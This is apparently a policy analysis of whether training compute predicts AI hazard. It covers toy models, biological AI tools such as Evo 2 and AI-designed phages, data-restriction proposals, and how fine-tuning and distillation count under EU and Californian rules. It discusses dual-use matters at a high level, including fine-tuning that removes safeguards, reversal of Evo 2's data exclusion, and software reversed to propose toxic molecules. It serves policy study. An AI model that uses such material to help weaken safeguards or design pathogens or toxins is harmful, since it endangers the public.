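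Training spend can help predict danger without determining it. Age doesn't determine health either, but a life insurer that ignored it would lose money. Defenders of compute thresholds already accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes compute as an imprecise indicator of harm that misses some risks altogether, and recommends using it only as a filter. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee called compute the "single best indicator" available, but added that a model's abilities also depend on its training data (testimony available at openparliament.ca).

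It's easy to think of a plausible case for every combination of cost and hazard:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | A small model that sorts a shop's customer emails | A hypothetical small model trained on restricted data about which mutations help a virus spread |
| **Costly** | A huge translation model whose developer spent most of the compute on adding languages | A leading general-purpose model that can break into well-protected computers, such as GPT-6 Astra |

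The table shows that cost and hazard can vary independently, which is what "orthogonal" loosely means, but it doesn't show how many models belong in each cell. If 990 models were cheap and harmless, 8 were costly and hazardous, and the other two cells had one model each, every cell would have an example, but the correlation between cost and hazard would be 0.89.

### A toy model

An invented scoring rule makes the difference between the two conclusions easier to see:

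hazard = log10(training compute) − 22, plus 4 if the developer used sensitive data

Every tenfold increase in compute adds one point to the hazard score, and training on sensitive data adds four. A general run of 10^26 FLOP scores 4, while a run of 10^23 FLOP on sensitive data scores 1 + 4 = 5. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the first costs about $190 million and the second about $190,000, so the cheaper model is rated more hazardous because of how the score is defined.

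To find the correlation across many models, suppose that the logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of 1, and that a share p of developers use sensitive data, regardless of how much compute they have. Differences in compute then contribute 1 to the variance of the hazard score, and differences in data contribute 16p(1 − p). The correlation between log-compute and hazard is

1 / √(1 + 16p(1 − p))

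| Share of models trained on sensitive data | Correlation between log-compute and hazard |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.45 |

The $190,000 model beats the $190 million model in every row. Someone could cite that pair as proof that spend and danger are unrelated, even if their correlation were 0.93.

The correlation would be lower if developers who used sensitive data also tended to train smaller models, as makers of specialised models might. But in this toy model it falls to zero only if half of all models use sensitive data and those models average a hundredth of the compute of the others (on a logarithmic scale). If 1 per cent of models used sensitive data, the same hundredfold difference would only lower the correlation from 0.93 to 0.92. Someone who thinks spend is unrelated to danger would therefore have to believe that dangerous training data are extremely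 common, or that extra compute adds far less to hazard than the scoring rule assumes.

### How much the content matters

There is decent evidence that training data influence how dangerous a model is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some types of data are "disproportionately responsible" for potentially dangerous capabilities. Developers can filter out hazardous material before training. Evidence in an earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), suggests that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This is plausible because a model can learn insults almost anywhere, while weapons work requires specialised knowledge.

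Filtering can also take little compute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a method that used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the training run that followed. A developer could therefore remove much of what would have made an expensive model dangerous in biology, with little change to its total cost or FLOP count.

The argument is weaker for cyber attacks. According to the 2025 update, customers value strong coding abilities that attackers can also misuse, so a developer can't simply filter them out. Researchers also don't know whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from innocuous data, or how this changes with scale. If large models can, a big enough general training run could partly make up for the lack of sensitive data.

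The amount of training also affects its content. A run on 20 trillion tokens has to draw on an enormous range of text, so unless somebody filtered that text, a large general model has probably absorbed much of the published literature on viruses and software flaws. Hooker's essay gives another reason to expect size to matter, which is that small models learn common patterns well, so larger models make most of their gains on rare items in the data. Instructions for growing a particular pathogen are presumably rare, so a larger model could retain details that a smaller model trained on the same papers would not.

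A critic can reply that the most dangerous information isn't in the published literature. Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist, makes this point in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Anthropic's Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, a classifier that blocks questions about nuclear weapons is irrelevant. More compute might help a model infer some missing facts, but it's unlikely to help it infer the results of secret experiments.

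### Scarce data and expert users

Khlaaf's point also weakens the claim that a small training run on hazardous content could be more dangerous than a large run without it. Governments guard nuclear secrets from people with small training budgets too. Someone who has obtained restricted weapons data may already be part of a weapons programme, so a model trained on that data would add less to what they could already do.

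But sensitive data may not stay secret. Data can leak, and scientists sometimes publish results before anyone notices how they could be misused. Once the data are out, many groups could afford to train a small model on them, and a compute threshold would not draw attention to any of those groups. The scarcity of sensitive data is therefore a good reason to expect few cheap and dangerous models, but it does not rule them out.

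Narrow models also tend to need expert users. A model that predicts how mutations change a virus might produce a list of scores, which would mean little to a novice, while a general-purpose model can explain its answers and suggest what to do next. Suppose, for illustration, that a general model could help ten million people and a narrow one could help a thousand experts, and that the same proportion of each group wants to cause an epidemic. The narrow model would have to add 10,000 times as much expected harm per would-be attacker to be equally dangerous. That would be hard for a small model, though it is possible, since most novices would fail with or without help and an expert might succeed.

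The need for expertise may also shrink. Hooker argues that risk belongs to whole systems, in which several models can work together and use tools. A general-purpose assistant could run a narrow biological model and explain the results to a beginner. The danger would come from the combination and would not show up in either model's FLOP count. The example doesn't fully support either side, because the assistant has to be capable enough to operate the biological model, so general training compute still matters.

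### When the exceptions matter most

The critics' best argument doesn't require a weak correlation, because a compute filter can still miss the few models that matter most.

The toy model shows how large this problem could be. It has a thousand AI models, ten of them trained on sensitive data. Their log-compute follows a bell curve centred on 10^23 FLOP, and a hazard score of 4 or more counts as dangerous. On average, about ten models are dangerous, and about eight of those were trained on sensitive data. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches only one dangerous model in seven, even though the correlation between log-compute and hazard is 0.93.

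If each point on the scale stands for ten times as much expected harm, a model trained on sensitive data is 10,000 times as dangerous as a general model of the same size. The ten models trained on sensitive data then account for about 99 per cent of all expected harm.

These results depend heavily on the invented bonus of four points. With a bonus of one point, the same threshold would catch about 86 per cent of the dangerous models, and the ten trained on sensitive data would account for about 9 per cent of the harm:

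| Bonus for sensitive data | Correlation | Share of dangerous models above 10^26 FLOP | Share of harm from the ten sensitive-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.93 | 14% | 99% |
| 1 point | 0.99 | 86% | 9% |

The correlation hardly changes, but the filter goes from nearly useless to fairly good. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much hazard sensitive data adds, and measuring the overall correlation more precisely wouldn't settle it.

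Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to Newsom and the academic critics, defends compute thresholds as a practical filter. The leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. Testing every model directly might catch dangerous ones that a threshold would miss, but it would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of harmless models, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. This is a strong argument against testing every model, but a weaker one against adding a second trigger for models trained on sensitive data.

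In the original toy model, a regulator who examined every AI model that exceeded 10^26 FLOP or used sensitive data would look at about eleven models in a thousand and find all the dangerous ones. In practice, the regulator would have to decide which data count as sensitive and then find out who was using them. The second task may be harder, because a cloud provider can estimate a customer's compute use without seeing the training data.

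## Specialised models trained on biological and chemical data

How much danger sensitive training data adds is partly an empirical question, and biology and chemistry are good fields in which to study it. Researchers in both fields build specialised models that learn from one kind of data and do a narrow range of tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new drugs. Many of these models need far less compute than a leading language model. If a small training run on sensitive data can produce a more dangerous model than a very large general run, the first examples should appear in these fields.

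### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described reversing the goal of their drug-discovery software. The software proposes molecules and uses predictive models to score each one for likely usefulness and toxicity. It normally penalises toxicity, but the team changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria. They included some known chemical weapons, which had not been in the training data, and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

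Six hours on one server is very little computing, so the harmless and harmful versions of the software would have had almost the same FLOP count. A regulator who looked only at compute could not have told them apart.

But a regulator who looked only at data would have had the same trouble. Drug companies need data on toxicity to avoid poisoning patients, and the team used the same kind of data to look for poisons. The case shows that compute doesn't determine danger, but the danger came mostly from what the team asked the software to do rather than from unusually sensitive data.

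The demonstration also produced only a list of molecules. The team made none of them, so nobody knows how many are stable, how many a chemist could manufacture, or how many are as poisonous as the software predicted. An attacker would still have to make a substance, test it and deliver it to victims. The software gives an attacker almost no extra help with the known weapons on the list, because chemists have known about them for decades.

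Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that existing tools could design toxins but that the resulting threats would probably be local. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so models trained on the genetic sequences of living things and viruses are more relevant to harm on the scale of a pandemic.

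### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome language model built by the Arc Institute in California with Stanford University, NVIDIA and others. It works much like a language model for text, except that its tokens are the four chemical letters of DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. This lets it estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, because damaging mutations tend to lower the probability the model assigns to a sequence. It can also write new DNA by predicting one letter after another.

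*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes two versions of Evo 2, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The table below gives estimates of their training compute, using the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, and their chip costs, at $2.74 per H100 hour. Figures for the earlier Evo 1 come from NVIDIA and assume that training used each letter of its dataset once.

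| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | $24,000 |
| Evo 2 (smaller) | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | $190,000 |
| Evo 2 (larger) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |

These estimates are rough, partly because the rule describes ordinary language models and Evo 2 has a different internal design. The larger Evo 2 is still clearly below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, by a factor of four to five. It is fairly large for a biology model, but a large company could easily afford the training run.

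The developers left out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They then checked whether the exclusion had worked:

- Evo 2 was bad at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses.
- Its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses had no correlation with how well the mutated proteins worked. For bacterial and human proteins, by contrast, it was competitive with the best comparable models.
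- When the researchers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, its accuracy was essentially random.

Brixi and colleagues released the model's parameters, code and training data for anyone to download, so they couldn't monitor users or block requests. Any safeguards would have to be built into the model.

The developers treated training data as the source of the hazard. The larger Evo 2 took about 180 times as much compute as Evo 1, and they made the same exclusion for both. They removed the material they thought would make the larger model dangerous, then released it publicly. They could have trained a smaller model or kept the larger one private if they had thought compute was the main problem. Removing the material probably made little difference to the FLOP count, because viral genomes are tiny (typically thousands of letters, against about three billion for a human). A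 version of Evo 2 that included them could therefore have had nearly the same training compute but a very different level of hazard.

Similarly, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein model, noticeably reduced its performance on tests about viruses, according to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. The paper also reports that later work partly reversed the effect of excluding data from Evo 2's training, so leaving data out is not a permanent safeguard once a model is public.

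### AI-designed phages

King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes, which was possible because the developers had kept phages in the training data. They used a well-studied phage that infects a harmless strain of *E. coli* as a template, and gave the models further training on its relatives. The models wrote thousands of genomes, which the team screened by computer. The team then had nearly 300 of them made and tested them in the laboratory. Sixteen worked, a little over 5 per cent.

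Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that some of the new phages killed bacteria faster than the natural phage used as their template. A mixture of the new phages also quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. This could be useful in medicine, since doctors are running out of antibiotics that work against some infections.

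King's team used 7-billion-parameter models, so pre-training took about 10^23 FLOP or less, which is at most a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the Californian one. The result shows that a model trained with little compute can do something remarkable in biology, and that a threshold designed for language models would not have flagged it.

The phage result doesn't show that a cheap model can be catastrophically dangerous. The phages can't infect people, and the models weren't trained on viruses that can. The template genome is also one of the smallest and best understood in biology, with about 5,400 letters and 11 genes.

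Longer genomes would be harder to design. If each stretch of a genome had an independent chance of containing a fatal mistake, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it from about 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, or one in 350. At five times the length, about one design in two million would work. These figures aren't a forecast, because better models could make fewer mistakes, but they illustrate why CAS, a scientific information service, considers building and screening designs a bigger barrier to useful phages than computing. Under this assumption, the number of designs to test rises much faster than the cost of modelling, so training would be only a small part of a dangerous project's total cost.

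The phages also show how quickly assessments can go out of date. In 2025, the National Academies concluded that no available tool could design a new virus and that no known dataset could train one to do so. King's team published the first version of its results that September, so the conclusion was wrong about viruses in general within months. It could still hold for viruses that threaten people, which the National Academies may have been mainly thinking of.

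### An index of biological tools

Understanding how hazard relates to compute across the field requires comparing many models. The most systematic attempt to rank biological tools is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe (part of the American research organisation RAND) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank).

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how it worked. The researchers looked for tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They found 1,131 and narrowed these down to 57 of the most advanced. They scored each finalist on two main things, its capabilities relevant to misuse and its maturity and availability, and combined the results:

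| Result | Share of finalists | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action ("Red") | 23% | 13 |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 26% | 15 |
| No immediate action | 51% | 29 |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports the numbers of Red and Amber tools and states that several Red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. More than 60 per cent of the Red tools, or at least eight of the thirteen, were open source. RAND is now developing the index into an observatory that will track new tools.

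The index doesn't show whether hazard rises with compute. Zakaria says that many biological tools need only modest compute and open datasets, so they escape controls designed for language models. But that claim about the field in general doesn't show whether the Red tools took more or less compute than the others. Outsiders can't easily check because, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index doesn't name the tools it scored.

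Even a full list of scores and FLOP counts would need careful interpretation. The researchers selected 57 advanced tools, and a correlation may not show up in so narrow a group, just as it might not among the largest language models of a single year. The score also includes availability, so a modest tool that anyone can download could outrank a better one that a drug company keeps private. Including availability is reasonable for measuring danger, since access matters, but it would make the ranking a poor test of whether compute predicts hazardous capability.

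The index is therefore decent evidence that worrying tools exist and that many are easy to get, but a regulator can't use it to work out how many of them a compute threshold would miss.

### The 10^23 threshold in the 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that set a separate compute threshold for biological models. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins, using more than 10^23 operations. They also had to report the results of its safety tests. The order's general threshold was much higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

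The order's compute threshold for models trained on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. In the toy scoring rule, where each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of hazard, this would be like assuming that biological sequence data add three points. The order in effect adopted part of the critics' argument, that a FLOP used on some kinds of data deserves more attention than one used on others.

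Compute has been used to choose among biological models, but it's not clear that this works. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that the usual justification for compute thresholds comes from chatbots, whose abilities compute predicts well. How well compute predicts the abilities and risks of biological tools is an open question, so a threshold may miss the risky ones.

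Evo 1 falls well below the order's reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. The smaller Evo 2 model is estimated at 1.008 × 10^23, but the estimate is too rough to show whether it crosses the threshold. The larger one exceeds it by a factor of about 22. The training data for all three models excludes dangerous viruses. A model the size of Evo 1 trained on detailed data about human pathogens would probably deserve more scrutiny than any of them, but the order would not have required a report on it.

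The data category was also crude. A model trained only on plant genomes could exceed the biological threshold even if its training data contained nothing useful to a terrorist. The word "primarily" also exempted some models trained on mixed data. Suppose a developer used 10^25 FLOP to train a general model, and a tenth of the training data were DNA. About 10^24 FLOP would have gone to biology, ten times the biological threshold, but the model would have been subject to neither limit.

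These problems come from how the order defined its test. They don't show that a combined test of data and compute is a bad idea, and a narrower definition of the data would fix several of them.

### Controlling the data

Two publications from early 2026 try to supply such a definition. In Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy paper in the journal *Science*, the proposal is to limit access to a small part of new biological data, much as governments already do with medical records. The longer *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five "Biosecurity Data Levels", according to what a model could learn from the data:

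| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below. This includes the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or avoid detection |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | What makes viruses with pandemic potential worse than their known natural forms |

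Level 0 data would stay completely open, and restrictions would tighten with each level above it. Evo 2's developers went further than this scheme would have required by leaving out even Level 1 data, the least hazardous of the restricted data.

For the most hazardous data, the paper recommends secure research environments. An approved scientist would send code to the computers that hold the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. If the scientist trained a model on highly hazardous data, the model's parameters would have to stay there. This would make a data-based trigger easier to enforce, because if the data never leave those computers, the regulator doesn't have to search the world's data centres for people training on them.

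Some researchers would rather control data than compute, because computers and coding skills are now widely available and a small biological model doesn't need much of either. Data on how particular mutations change a virus are scarcer, because someone has to produce them in a laboratory. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) describes the National Academies' similar view that data are the leading indicator of new abilities in biological AI, and that good datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein structures.

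The proposal covers only new data and would do nothing about what is already public. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do in order to predict it. According to the proposal, some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can do this for the properties that matter most, more compute could partly make up for missing data, so restricting the measurements will achieve less and the levels will need revision.

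Restricting data also hinders research. Scientists shared data on the COVID-19 virus quickly and openly, and vaccine developers benefited. The proposal would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would have to do this within days, when the same data might also be unusually useful to an attacker.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both papers, wants legitimate researchers to have access to sensitive data but objects to posting it for anonymous download, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). This is a fairly modest demand. Most people who download such data probably have good reasons, but at present nobody could identify those who don't.

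Other proposals restrict the tools themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework published in January by the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, under which access to a biological model would depend on how risky it is. In August, RAND (2026) proposed a strategy of nine safeguards, none of which is a compute threshold. Three would limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and the rest include screening buyers of biological materials, detecting misuse and responding quickly to outbreaks.

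Steph Guerra, who led RAND's work, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She was more worried about open tools and data than about those belonging to drug companies, which already restrict access. That is another reason to doubt that spending tracks danger in this field, because an attacker can get a university's free tool but not a rich company's, which may be better.

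### Expert users and larger models

Defenders of compute thresholds can cite the phage project as further evidence that narrow models need expert users. King's team included experienced laboratory scientists, and about 95 per cent of the designs they tested still failed.

The need for expertise limits the number of potential attackers, but not how bad the worst attack could be. GovAI says that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible without making attacks easier for beginners. A state weapons programme already has the expertise, and if a model helped it design something worse than anything in nature, a very small number of users could account for most of the expected harm. But such a programme could also afford its own large training run, so it wouldn't necessarily depend on a cheap public model.

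Harvard's Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained staff, equipment and experimental testing among the remaining obstacles to misuse, but judges that physical obstacles are weakening. Users may also stop needing to understand the tools themselves. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will soon routinely have general-purpose AI agents run narrow biological tools for them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on tools for design and experimental planning, especially when AI agents use them, and leaves out many tools that only classify or interpret data.

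If Moulange is right, releasing a better agent could make an existing biological tool more dangerous. A compute threshold might cover the agent, but the tool would still need attention because the agent could do little in this area without it.

Defenders can also reply that compute may still be a good guide among biological models, even if it can't be used to compare them with chatbots. Evo 2 offers some support for this. Its larger version took 22 times as much compute to train as the smaller one, and both learned from the same collection of genomes. Brixi and colleagues found that the larger version predicted DNA better, was more sensitive to damage in certain kinds of genetic material, and completed genes more accurately.

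The advantage isn't universal. On a test of predicting whether single-letter changes in human genes cause disease, the larger Evo 2 came fourth and the smaller came fifth. AlphaMissense, a model specialised in that kind of prediction, was among the three that beat them. The developers have since released a version with 20 billion parameters, which, according to the *Evo 2* project page, matches the 40-billion-parameter version's performance at twice the speed. This shows that parameter count can be a misleading guide to performance even within one family of models, though it doesn't establish that the new version took less training compute.

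Evo 2's results also suggest that the toy scoring rule is wrong to add points for compute and sensitive data separately, which lets a large enough general run always make up for missing data. Evo 2 was trained with a lot of compute but without the sensitive data. It became very good at the biology it trained on but remained close to useless on human viruses. In this field, compute seems to multiply the value of relevant data, so extra compute adds little without such data but could make a model considerably more hazardous when there is plenty of it.

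A regulator who accepted this would first check whether a model was trained on hazardous data, and use compute only to choose among the models that were. The 2023 order had roughly that form, but its first test was whether most of the data were biological, which is true of many harmless models.

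## Small training runs that build on large models

Someone with sensitive data and a small budget would probably download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and fine-tune it. This is usually cheaper and more effective than training a model from scratch. The fine-tuning run may be tiny, but it starts from parameters that took a large run to produce. Whether the result counts as a small model or a large one depends on whether the FLOP count includes the compute used to train the original (or "base") model or only the compute added by fine-tuning.

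### Added and inherited compute

The earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on another 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, adds

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^8) ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 29 hours of work for one H100, or $80 at $2.74 an hour. (The model is too big for one chip's memory, so in practice several chips would share the work.)

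| | FLOP | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the base model | 6.3 × 10^24 | $12 million |
| Added by fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^19 | $80 |
| Total | 6.3 × 10^24 | $12 million |

The added compute is one part in 150,000 and vanishes when the total is rounded.

Without the inherited compute, the $80 would certainly buy only a very poor model. According to the corrected scaling formula, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 100 million tokens would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 1 per cent, against 14.5 per cent for the base model, though the formula isn't reliable for a run with so few tokens per parameter.

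Fine-tuning therefore gives each side part of what it wants. In the toy scoring rule, a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a hazard score of 4. If the 100 million tokens were sensitive enough to earn the full four-point bonus, the fine-tuned model would score 6.8. A critic can say that an $80 run has produced something more hazardous than a $190 million run. A defender of compute can reply that the result is a large model, with only about a sixteenth of the larger model's compute, and that the same data and the same $80 would score 1.6 without the base. (The full bonus is generous, since a little data at the end of training may teach a model less than a whole run devoted to the subject.)

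Both are right, because added cost indicates how many people could have made the model, while total compute is the better guide to what the model can do. Any threshold below which models are safe would therefore have to be set in total compute. But total compute is a poor way to pick out dangerous modified models, because a harmless fine-tune of the same base, such as one for writing wedding speeches, also has a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

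### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that a developer trained into a model. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) suggests that this mostly uncovers behaviour the model was already capable of, though the tests it describes used models that are now old.

Adding hazardous knowledge is different because it gives the model a new capability. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argue that cheaper fine-tuning will lead more small groups to attempt attacks. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change what a group hopes to gain from an attack, which depends on its motives. But an attack becomes easier if a fine-tuned model can coach the group through the difficult parts. It could also become harder, because governments can use the same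 methods to watch for attackers and stop them. Chan and colleagues conclude that attacks would become easier overall, so some groups that would otherwise have been deterred would go ahead.

Chan and Bucknall's team argued this rather than measuring it. They accepted that the models of 2023 did not seem to help with chemical weapons, and their argument was about later ones. They also allowed that better defences could reduce the total damage even if the number of attacks rose. The argument holds only if the attackers have suitable data. At $80 a run, compute is hardly an obstacle to fine-tuning, so the scarcity of sensitive data matters even more there than in training from scratch.

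FLOP counts also leave out much of what has made fine-tuning more accessible. Chan and colleagues describe a method that adjusts about one in 10,000 of the parameters that ordinary fine-tuning would, with similar results. It saves at most about a third of the FLOP, because the computer still has to run the whole model and trace the error back through it. The larger saving is in memory. When researchers combined the method with storing the parameters less precisely, they needed about a fifteenth as much memory, so people could fine-tune models on far more modest equipment.

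Further training can improve general skills as well as add knowledge. Epoch AI, in an analysis written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, discusses reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through hard problems at length. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10 to 71 per cent on a competition mathematics test during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The o1 comparison is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-4o was the base model or published compute figures.

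The analysis estimates that spending o1's extra compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Compute added late can therefore raise scores much more per FLOP than the compute inherited from the base model. But the method needs a strong base model, so the inherited compute still matters.

### Distillation

A developer can also benefit from a large model without having its parameters. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, this process uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the outputs, and train the student, but policies typically count only the student's training.

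Suppose a teacher model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses 400 billion parameters for each token and generates 100 billion tokens of text. Another developer then trains an 8-billion-parameter student model on that text.

| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 10^26 |
| Writing the text (2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^11) | 8 × 10^22 |
| Training the student (6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^11) | 4.8 × 10^21 |

The student's own run costs about $9,000 and uses about one twenty-thousandth of the teacher's training compute. A measure that counts only that run leaves out the source of most of the student's ability.

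However, counting all of the teacher's compute would be a worse mistake than counting all of a base model's. A fine-tuned model starts with everything its base model learned, while a student gets from its teacher only what the teacher's outputs convey, and a small student may not be able to absorb all of that. If a thousand developers each trained a student on a few pages of the same teacher's output, a full count would classify all thousand students as giant models. The student's developer also often can't find out how much compute the teacher used.

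Researchers disagree about how much a student model learns from its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. But Chan and colleagues cite conflicting results from studies that trained small models on the answers of stronger ones. Some found large improvements, while others found that the students mostly copied the style of the answers and became little more accurate. The difference matters for danger because a student that writes like an expert but gets the details wrong won't be much use to someone attacking a computer network.

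The teacher's safeguards may also limit what the student learns. If a closed model refuses to help with weapons, its answers won't contain much that would teach a student to help with them. Such refusals offer less protection against cyber attacks, which rely on ordinary programming skills. Once the student exists, its developer can publish it, and the company that monitored the teacher's users can't monitor the student's.

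The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count some of the teacher's compute but not all of it. When developers check a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they should include the compute used to generate any training data that isn't public, even for samples they later threw away. They can leave out the teacher's training and any public text written by AI, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The total for the student above would be about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the threshold. Generating data can still add noticeably to a model's total. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI puts the compute used to generate data at about a quarter of the pre-training compute.

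### How the rules count modified models

When one company modifies a model that another company trained, lawmakers have to decide whether the company that modified it has its own legal duties. If they counted only the compute used for the modification, almost no modification would reach a threshold designed for whole training runs. But if the only test were the combined compute of the original training and the modification, anyone who spent $80 modifying a large open-weight model could be classed as a frontier developer.

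California's vetoed SB 1047 set a high bar. According to the text published by AGORA, a fine-tuned model would have been newly covered only if all of these were true:

- the base model was itself covered, meaning that it exceeded the bill's main compute and cost thresholds;
- the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations;
- the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The $10 million condition would make no difference at recent prices. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $57 million at $2.74 per chip-hour, and would cost less than $10 million only if the price fell below 48 cents per chip-hour.

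SB 1047 addressed smaller modifications by requiring the original developer to have a safety plan before training a covered model. The plan had to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. This was a sensible approach to small changes to the largest models, because the original developer can test for them before release. But it did not cover a base model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, such as the 70-billion-parameter example, no matter how dangerous the data someone added.

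Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the American law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. SB 53's threshold is also 10^26 FLOP, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that it applies to the total compute from initial training and later fine-tuning or other modifications. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

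A total count could also cover someone who makes a trivial change to a model already above the threshold. But according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts hobbyists and most start-ups, including a small company that fine-tunes a huge model on dangerous data.

In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its "provider", with legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on 5 trillion more tokens, which would cost about $4 million. The $80 fine-tune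 falls short of that threshold by a factor of 50,000.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because processing a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, someone could train a small model on much more additional data than a large one before becoming a provider. An earlier draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Even that was about 70 times the compute of the $80 fine-tune. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

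The one-third test treats models of different sizes fairly, but it still measures how much data someone added, not what the data contained. It would not have caught training like R1-Zero's if an outside company had done it, because that training used only a fifth of the original compute. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent of the original compute, and nearly double the total without any of them reaching the threshold. The Commission could still decide that one of these changes was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

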